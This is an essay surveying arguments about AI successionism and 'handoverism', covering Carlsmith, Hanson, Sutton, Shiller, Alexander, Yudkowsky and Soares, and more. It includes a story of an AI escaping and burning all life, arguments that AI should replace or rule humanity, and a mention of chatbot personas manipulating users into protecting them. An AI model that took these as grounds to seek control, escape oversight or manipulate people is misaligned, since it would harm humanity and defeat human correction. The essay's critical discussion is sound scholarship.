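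The problem extends even to people whose values seem close. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two might support the same charities all their lives, but given control of the universe, the classical utilitarian would fill it with bliss and the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty. Yudkowsky once wrote that if you started altering an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, the value of what an AI made from it would fall rapidly. Carlsmith therefore wonders whether classical utilitarians would split into factions with slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure, each regarding the others' universes as wasted.

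Carlsmith says nobody has yet defended the convenient hypothesis that people would agree on values after enough reflection. He quotes Yudkowsky, who doubts that AIs would come to agree with us because reality corrects false beliefs but not values. Carlsmith asks why the same argument wouldn't apply to people. Humans do start closer together, because they share genes, bodies and upbringing, but he asks how close they would need to be to end up agreeing.

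Taken to its limit, the argument implies that you can trust only your present self, since even reading a book tomorrow might change you slightly. Carlsmith says this isn't Yudkowsky's view, and he himself thinks a great many humans would create a far better future than a paperclip-making AI would. But he argues that Yudkowsky's premises lead toward trusting only yourself unless something blocks that conclusion.

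Shared power could stop them. Suppose Bob cares only about x and Sally only about y, and both always want more. If Bob controls all 100 units, Sally gets nothing she wants. If each controls half, each gets 50. This equal split is also the best result under either formula for someone who values both goods, and it doesn't require Bob or Sally to change their mind.

Human societies already work partly like this. People have never shared a single utility function, and Carlsmith says that because of courts, elections and other checks, we don't have to find out what our neighbours would do as dictators of the universe. On this view, aligning AI depends less on perfect values than on keeping anyone, human or machine, from having total control.

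But dividing power among many AIs isn't enough. If one wants staples and another wants thumbtacks, they may live in peace with each other and still leave nothing for us. In the example, somebody who cares about y has to control some resources. Carlsmith concludes that those who care about goodness need enough power to protect it, but they don't need to rule.

A reader of the essay warned against concluding that every powerful newcomer with different values makes us worse off. By that reasoning, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, because it adds people who don't share our exact values and reduces our share of power. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. That seems right, but it depends on the fact that most newcomers work, trade and obey the law. The reader accepted that the argument would not cover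 AIs inclined to go to war or to side together against humans.

### Hanson turns against drift

Hanson used to describe changes in human values cheerfully. In his 2023 Quillette article, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, he wrote that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they will become. That same year, according to Lantz's paraphrase, he told Grace that reducing the risk of descendants forgetting what we care about seemed neither feasible nor fair.

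By 2024 Hanson was worried about human culture itself. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises a talk at that year's Manifest conference, in which he said he was "scared" and that there would be "hell to pay". He thinks competition between species does more to produce useful adaptations than change within a species, and that the same is true of cultures. There used to be many cultures, and famine and war harmed those with bad customs. Now there are far fewer, most change happens inside them, and peace and plenty let bad customs survive. If only one culture remains and a custom that does long-term harm spreads through it, there will be no other culture to copy.

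Hanson (2024), in *I Fear Maladaptive Culture*, adds that our rapid changes in norms are "not mostly driven by reason". He had told Mowshowitz much the same a year earlier without sounding alarmed. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a later post in which he says he has lost his trust in something he had "implicitly and deeply loved" and can no longer stay loyal to his culture.

Hanson's proposed cure, in *The End of Culture*, is to replace accidental changes in culture with "deliberate steering". People would first have to learn how to manage cultures, perhaps by practising on companies. They would also need more competent governments. Hanson suggests governments run for profit, or futarchy, his own system in which betting markets help choose policies. The hardest step would be getting people to value adaptation. Markets might estimate how well a small group would do in the future,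 and its leaders would earn a reward when the estimate rose and lose their jobs when it fell.

This changes his position more than he seems to admit. In 2012 he called central control over values "value totalitarianism", but he now wants somebody to steer them, although competing markets are less frightening than central control. He has also accepted Carlsmith's point that uncontrolled change in human values may be a reason for alarm. He can still argue that people who fear drift in AI values should fear it in human values too, but he can no longer reassure them that drift among humans has always turned out fine.

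Hanson still disagrees with Yudkowsky about what would count as success. Yudkowsky wants the future to keep what people value. In these posts, Hanson wants cultures to be adaptive, which means roughly that they survive and spread. A society can survive and spread for a very long time while treating people horribly, as slave-owning societies did.

The difference matters most for AI. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, Hanson hopes that companies will compete freely to produce AIs, so that AI cultures with bad customs lose out and drift ends. He worries that people might love AIs so much that they protect them from the market, or fear them so much that they pass laws tying AI to human culture. Yudkowsky regards passing on human values as the only way to save the future, but Hanson fears that AIs would then inherit our cultural drift.

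A reader asked why anyone would want more adaptive AI cultures, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut people out. Hanson told Grace that no realistic process of evolution would favour a mind that wanted only paperclips, which partly answers the question. But competition favours whatever helps a firm or an AI to grow, so markets won't provide the things people enjoy that don't contribute to growth unless someone with money still wants them.

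## Would the successors' own values be worth anything?

People who ask whether the values of AI successors matter may have any of three attitudes in mind. A grandmother who rejects everything her grandson believes still has all three toward him. She cares whether he is in pain, she expects the world to be tolerable when his generation runs it, and she would leave her house to him rather than to a stranger.

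In caring about his pain, she treats him as a moral patient, a being whose welfare counts morally for its own sake. In judging his generation, she is judging the future its values will produce. She leaves him the house because he descends from her, which she thinks gives him a special claim. Human children usually qualify on all three counts, so parents seldom have to say which one they are relying on, but other possible heirs may qualify on some counts and not others.

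| Who comes next | Does its welfare count? | Would the future it shapes be good? | Does it descend from people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary grandchild | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A grandchild who becomes a tyrant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kind and curious aliens | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unfeeling software that runs hospitals | No | Yes, while there are patients | Yes |
| An unfeeling paperclip maximiser | No | No | Yes |

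The last column uses Hanson's loose definition of a descendant. By that definition the paperclip maximiser is as much our descendant as the grandchild is, so descent alone can't be a reason to welcome a successor.

### Hanson's mind children

Hanson argued from descent in his 2023 Quillette article on "mind children". He used "genes" to mean whatever parts of a person code for her behaviour and that of her descendants. For billions of years these were mostly DNA, but he thinks that for at least ten thousand years most human genes, in this wide sense, have been cultural. People want AIs to share their world, so they are giving AIs tendencies to "express and value" things such as awe, laughter, friendship, music, law and liberty. AIs that help to build better AIs will tend to pass these on. On his account, AIs therefore carry our genes, which makes them our descendants, and natural selection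 favours creatures that favour their descendants.

Moravec was less alarmed than many people about intelligent machines because he expected them to resemble us closely. Kulveit (2025), in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, quotes him as calling them "built in our image and likeness, ourselves in more potent form". Hanson asks for much less resemblance, telling readers to favour even descendants who differ greatly from them.

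Selection favours some behaviour that nobody would recommend. In some spider species, the mother lets her young eat her alive, because well-fed spiderlings spread her genes better than she could by surviving. In 2023 a court in The Hague ordered a man who had probably fathered at least 550 children to stop donating sperm. He had been very successful at spreading his genes, but it doesn't follow that other men should copy him. Selection explains which traits spread. To show what people should want, Hanson also needs the premise that people should want their genes to spread, which few people accept.

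Treating culture like genes doesn't help, because an idea can spread while the people who hold it do badly. If a billion machines store a lullaby after the last parent has died, the lullaby has spread further than ever even though no child hears it.

Hanson may be making the narrower point that if people fear AI because of an instinct that evolved for dealing with rival tribes, that instinct is a poor guide to their own offspring. That is fair, but parental love also evolved, for babies who share their parents' DNA. Warmth towards machines that someone has called children is just as likely to be misplaced, and neither instinct is evidence of what the machines will do.

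Hanson also compares stopping AI to stopping people from leaving Earth for fear that settlers, with so much more space, will one day dominate and might even kill everyone at home. He thinks stopping them would be a mistake, because until the settlers exist they are simply some of our possible descendants. The comparison is persuasive partly because we know that the settlers will be human. They will feel pain and love their children as people on Earth do, so we don't have to ask whether their welfare counts.

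Hanson allows one exception, for people who expect their own descendants to be worse suited to space than other people's. Nearly every parent is in a similar position with AI, since human children can't follow AIs into what he calls "mind-space". Hanson could answer that the AIs will carry the parents' culture there. But a model learns from the writing of millions of strangers, and any one family's share of that writing is tiny.

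The argument also requires AIs to inherit human traits. Hanson treats expressing laughter and valuing it as one trait, but a model can express a value it may not have. Each generation must also copy the traits accurately. If each generation of AIs passed on 99 percent of them, about 30 percent would be left after 120 generations. Competition would probably determine which ones survived. Law, markets and inquiry are useful in almost any economy, but it's less obvious what an AI would gain from awe.

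### Sutton's grounds for pride

Sutton's technical views make the problem worse for Hanson. In the interview with Patel, Sutton argued that language models are the wrong starting point because they imitate people instead of learning from the consequences of their own actions. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them. He cites as a precedent AlphaZero, a game-playing program that improved on its predecessor by using no human knowledge. If Sutton is right, the most capable successors will inherit much less of human culture than Hanson supposes.

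Sutton is proud of such machines for a different reason. He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust becomes stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and life gives rise to designed beings. People, animals and plants are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. He says we will understand designed minds and so be able to change them. Today's neural networks fit this description poorly. They are more like babies than buildings in this respect, because training produces them and their makers can't interpret most of the result.

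He also thinks succession is inevitable, whether by AIs or by AI-augmented people. His argument has four steps: no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, researchers will work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power. Patel accepted all four. The argument is about who will be in charge, and Sutton granted that the outcome could still be good or bad.

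Sutton is open to change because he thinks the current situation is "pretty bad". Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s who was tired of the tsar would still have wanted to know what kind of change would come. Sutton agreed that people should try to make the future good and that change should be voluntary.

### Is anybody there?

Sutton suggested setting aside the human standpoint and taking the universe's. The journalist Sigal Samuel doesn't believe the universe has one. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she writes that value is always value to someone, and that "we're valuable to us". That seems right, but it applies equally to the successors if they have experiences, because their lives can then be valuable to them. Nothing is valuable to a successor that has no experiences.

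The blogger Scott Alexander puts consciousness, the capacity to have experiences, first among his conditions for accepting a successor. In *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), he writes that its disappearance from the universe would feel like a loss, maybe a total one. If we are lucky, he says, consciousness is a basic feature of information processing, and anything clever enough to outcompete us will have at least as much of it as we do. But perhaps only a few kinds of processing produce it, and he notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, which existing AIs lack. This is weak evidence, because brain waves might only be a side effect of how neurons work.

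Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a reason for more optimism. If neurons control everything we do, and artificial parts can do the work of neurons, then engineers can eventually build a creature that acts just as we do, and it would be hard to insist that it felt nothing. This argument is fairly persuasive for a machine that copies the brain part by part, but less so for a language model, which produces human-sounding sentences differently.

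Asking AI models whether they are conscious won't settle the question, because we can explain either answer without assuming it is true. Kulveit points out that companies often instruct their models to deny being conscious, while some chatbot personas spread by claiming to be conscious and making people feel protective of them.

Even if we knew that AI successors could feel, we wouldn't know whether a future run by them would be good. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can feel. If a good life consists in getting what you want, its life might go very well in a universe full of paperclips. If a good life needs friendship or knowledge for its own sake, its life might have nothing good in it. It would be wrong to torture it for fun on either view, but neither view implies that it should control the galaxy.

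*Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, describes a future with nobody in it. In the story, which Soares wrote, an engineer who values complexity is pleased to think that an AI's values won't be simple. The AI then escapes, burns every living thing for fuel, and fills the galaxies with puppet shows that satisfy drives it picked up in training. The result is complex, since no two puppets say the same thing. But the puppets feel nothing, and the AI has had itself taken apart because an audience would have been a waste of resources.

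### The case for stepping aside

Shiller rules out empty futures by assuming that people will be able to build artificial minds with any trait that matters morally, including the capacity to fall in love or to find a theorem beautiful. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that can't be fulfilled. Under those conditions, he argues, people should arrange their own extinction and leave the planet's resources to beings who can live better lives.

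Shiller's argument begins with ordinary duties to the future. Suppose people go on heating the climate for a small profit, and later generations suffer badly. The choice also changes who meets whom and which children they have, so those who suffer would never have existed if people had chosen differently. Nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been, yet most of us think the choice is wrong. Whether it is wrong seems to depend on how well future beings live, whoever they turn out to be. Shiller then argues that if it is wrong to impose a large loss on the future for a small gain, we have a similar reason to make a small sacrifice to give the future a large gain. Replacing people with happier beings would be a very large gain.

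Nobody would have to die early. Each generation could have fewer children than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. A few small human communities could remain to preserve diversity. Shiller calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but he doesn't claim that people would be wrong to refuse or that anyone should be stopped from having children.

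He expects readers to object that our imperfections give life depth. He replies that designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount of misery. He answers those who would rather improve people by saying that human bodies are hard to fix and need a lot of farmland.

In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (2025), the philosopher Émile Torres divides views about extinction into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance by killing people. On further-loss views, it is also bad to lose everything that would have come afterwards. Pro-extinctionists think it would be better if humanity died out. Shiller's slow extinction removes most of what equivalence views object to, so the remaining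 question is whether the successors would make up for the loss of humanity's future.

Shiller finds it hard to see what people have that couldn't be replaced. One answer comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing that already exists even if we could exchange it for something better, just as parents wouldn't exchange their daughter for a happier one. Cohen allowed that a big enough improvement could outweigh this reason, so his view makes replacement harder to justify but doesn't rule it out.

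If we doubt that the successors would be conscious, their lives would have to be even better to justify replacing humans. Suppose the artificial lives would be k times as good as the human lives they replaced if the successors were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't, and let c be the chance that they are. Replacement then has the higher expected value whenever ck is more than 1. At a 10 percent chance, the artificial lives would have to be more than ten times as good. But someone who thought they could be a thousand times as good would have to accept replacement at a 1 percent chance, even though the successors would almost certainly not be conscious.

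Few people would take that bet, and they can decline it without giving up expected value, because they can wait. For a civilisation that might last a million years, fifty more years spent on the science of consciousness is 0.005 percent of that time, while going ahead too early might lose the value of all of it.

Shiller accepts that readers could reject his conclusion and infer that one of his assumptions is false. The weakest assumption for now is that designers can choose a mind's traits, since developers still sometimes teach a model something other than what they intended.

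### What would make a successor worthy?

Alexander's other conditions are ones that people take for granted in their children, because a newborn baby will grow up to meet them without anyone having planned it. He would be more willing to accept AIs as successors if they were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of the same models are already running, but he isn't sure whether a society of them would be more like a nation or a hive mind. He would also want them to have art, philosophy and curiosity. Any mind with a goal will study physics, because physics helps it to achieve that goal, whatever it is. Music looks more like an accident of how human brains developed, and a system optimised ruthlessly for one goal might lose it.

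If AIs met them too, Alexander could accept a future he only half understood. In his optimistic story, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy and remember their human ancestors fondly. Their art makes as little sense to us as *Ulysses* would to a caveman. They argue over politics and put up monuments to the great robots of the past.

Yudkowsky and Soares would apparently be glad of that future. Asked why they don't care about the values of anything but humans, they answer, "We do!" They care about the welfare of any mind, whatever it is made of and however strange its values, and they want humanity to build minds that surpass ours one day. They object to the superintelligence they expect soon because they think it probably wouldn't care whether other minds existed. They call the problem a "cosmic paradox of tolerance", because people who want a universe of many different minds can't give control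 of it to a mind that would remove the others. A diverse civilisation might have room for a few members who care nothing for variety or feeling, as long as they don't run it.

Their forecast rests partly on the claim that most possible minds don't value diversity, but that is only weak evidence about the minds companies will build. Leaving room for others is still a good condition for a successor to meet, however likely successors are to meet it.

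In *Humble Superintelligence*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) takes the risk of extinction seriously but is less sure of it than Yudkowsky and Soares, partly because a superintelligence might itself be humanity, or much of what is worth preserving in it, and so be "our worthy descendants". He also thinks designers could make it humble, just as a professor who knows far more about Kant than her students can still allow that one of them might be right about a passage. Such a superintelligence would test its plans in small steps and seek other people's approval first, even when it was confident.

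Humility would make a successor's other values less dangerous if they turned out to be slightly wrong, because somebody could still object in time. A commenter was less happy with another of Schwitzgebel's models, a Daoist superintelligence that sees people as a nature lover sees wild animals, because the commenter feared that nature lovers feel entitled to manage wildlife.

In a podcast interview for The Trajectory, Carlsmith described a worthy successor as a civilisation that grows wiser, rather than a single heir, with AIs as tools that help people think more clearly. Today's people could be among those who grow wiser, so they wouldn't need to be replaced.

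### An alien fleet

Even if an AI met all of Alexander's conditions, he would still have a doubt, which he explains with a story. Scientists intercept messages from an alien fleet and learn that it is coming to kill everyone and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are and presumably conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. If a computer virus could stop them, should people use it?

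Alexander thinks even Larry Page would say yes. Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" at Musk's birthday party in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life. Alexander asks whether it would have been racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks the rights to life, liberty and property come before any question of whose civilisation is better, and that beings who want to kill humanity aren't as superior as they think.

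The answer would hardly change if the aliens in the story were our relatives instead of strangers. Suppose the messages reveal that the crew's ancestors left Earth on a lost spaceship and that the crew still sings our songs. We would have more to talk about with them, but we would still use the virus.

Some people nevertheless want the future to belong to their own descendants. *Why I am not a successionist* states a preference for our actual descendants spreading over the planets, even if an AI successor would do it faster and produce more total welfare. It compares AI succession to chimpanzees raising llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees, and take over the planet. This scenario is meant to feel quite different from chimpanzees (or something like them) evolving into humans, and it does. But unlike the llamas, which learned nothing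 from the chimpanzees, language models have learned most of what they know from people.

People might avoid the problem by becoming the successors themselves. *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (Torres, 2026) distinguishes those who want AIs to displace us, "like an invasive species let loose on an island", from those who want to upload or enhance themselves, so that the new beings are transformed humans. Alexander doubts that merging with AI would last. For about ten years after Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess engine could beat an engine alone, but now the human adds nothing. Torres thinks both plans would end in the extinction of ordinary people, who would be useless to the posthumans and still use up resources. Family ties to the new beings would then do little to help anyone who hadn't been enhanced.

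Biological descent can't be the main source of a child's claim on her parents, because adopted children would then have a weaker claim than they do. Adoptive parents owe a child care because they took responsibility for her. In the same way, a company that created a conscious AI would owe it something, whatever the AI's values were. But only the company would owe it this, just as a daughter may expect to inherit her parents' house but not the neighbors' houses.

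### The people who want it to happen

Supporters of AI succession, known as successionists, now have some influence. In September 2025, Samuel attended an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor" at the New York Academy of Sciences. Other attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and think tanks that shape American AI policy. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told them that consciousness may be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame that humanity carries like a torch, and said AI might carry it much further. When a former congressman, Brad Carson, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

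Faggella at least makes the successor's worth depend on consciousness. A researcher from a major AI company told Samuel over drinks that it would be all right if no humans survived, because the AIs were trained on human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on. But a library also contains human text, so being trained on it isn't enough to make an AI a worthy successor.

Musk seems to have moved towards Page's side of their old quarrel. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, quotes his October 2026 post that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a larger one. Many readers took him to mean that machines should replace us, though he didn't say in the post what would happen to humans.

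Others expect AI to rule people without replacing them, an idea that critics call handoverism. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an AI lab employee who expects permanent rule by a superintelligence. He told her it wasn't the outcome he preferred, but that it was much better than everybody dying. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports a handover. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she wrote, so her estimate is an impression rather than a survey result.

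Company leaders reject the label. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a denial from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but argues that no company has a better plan for a world with superintelligence in it. Alexander has come closer to the idea since 2024. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) reports with dismay Alexander's view that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, people should simply ask it to arrange the universe as it sees fit. That would be hard to argue with if its benevolence were certain, but it is difficult to find out whether it is benevolent.

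Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he mostly asks why it spreads. People who build AI know the arguments that it could be disastrous, and they want to think of themselves as good. They also feel sad at the thought of becoming obsolete, and they have learned to expect that technology makes life better. An idea that relieves this tension will spread whether or not it is true. Builders who believe that AIs are our children and that their succession is inevitable can see themselves as heroes on the right side of history and expect a good future.

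A commenter objected that it is bad form to psychoanalyse opponents before answering them, and that someone could write much the same essay about people who fear AI. Kulveit replied that he had somewhat similar worries about the ideas of people who expect doom. The objection is sound, since a comforting belief may still be correct. But Kulveit also describes a confusion that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. People defend the modest claim that some form of succession might one day be desirable, then treat it as support for the much bolder claim that the succession now likely to happen would be good. Shiller defends the modest claim, for beings whose traits their makers have chosen with care, but the symposium researcher's argument depended on the bolder one.
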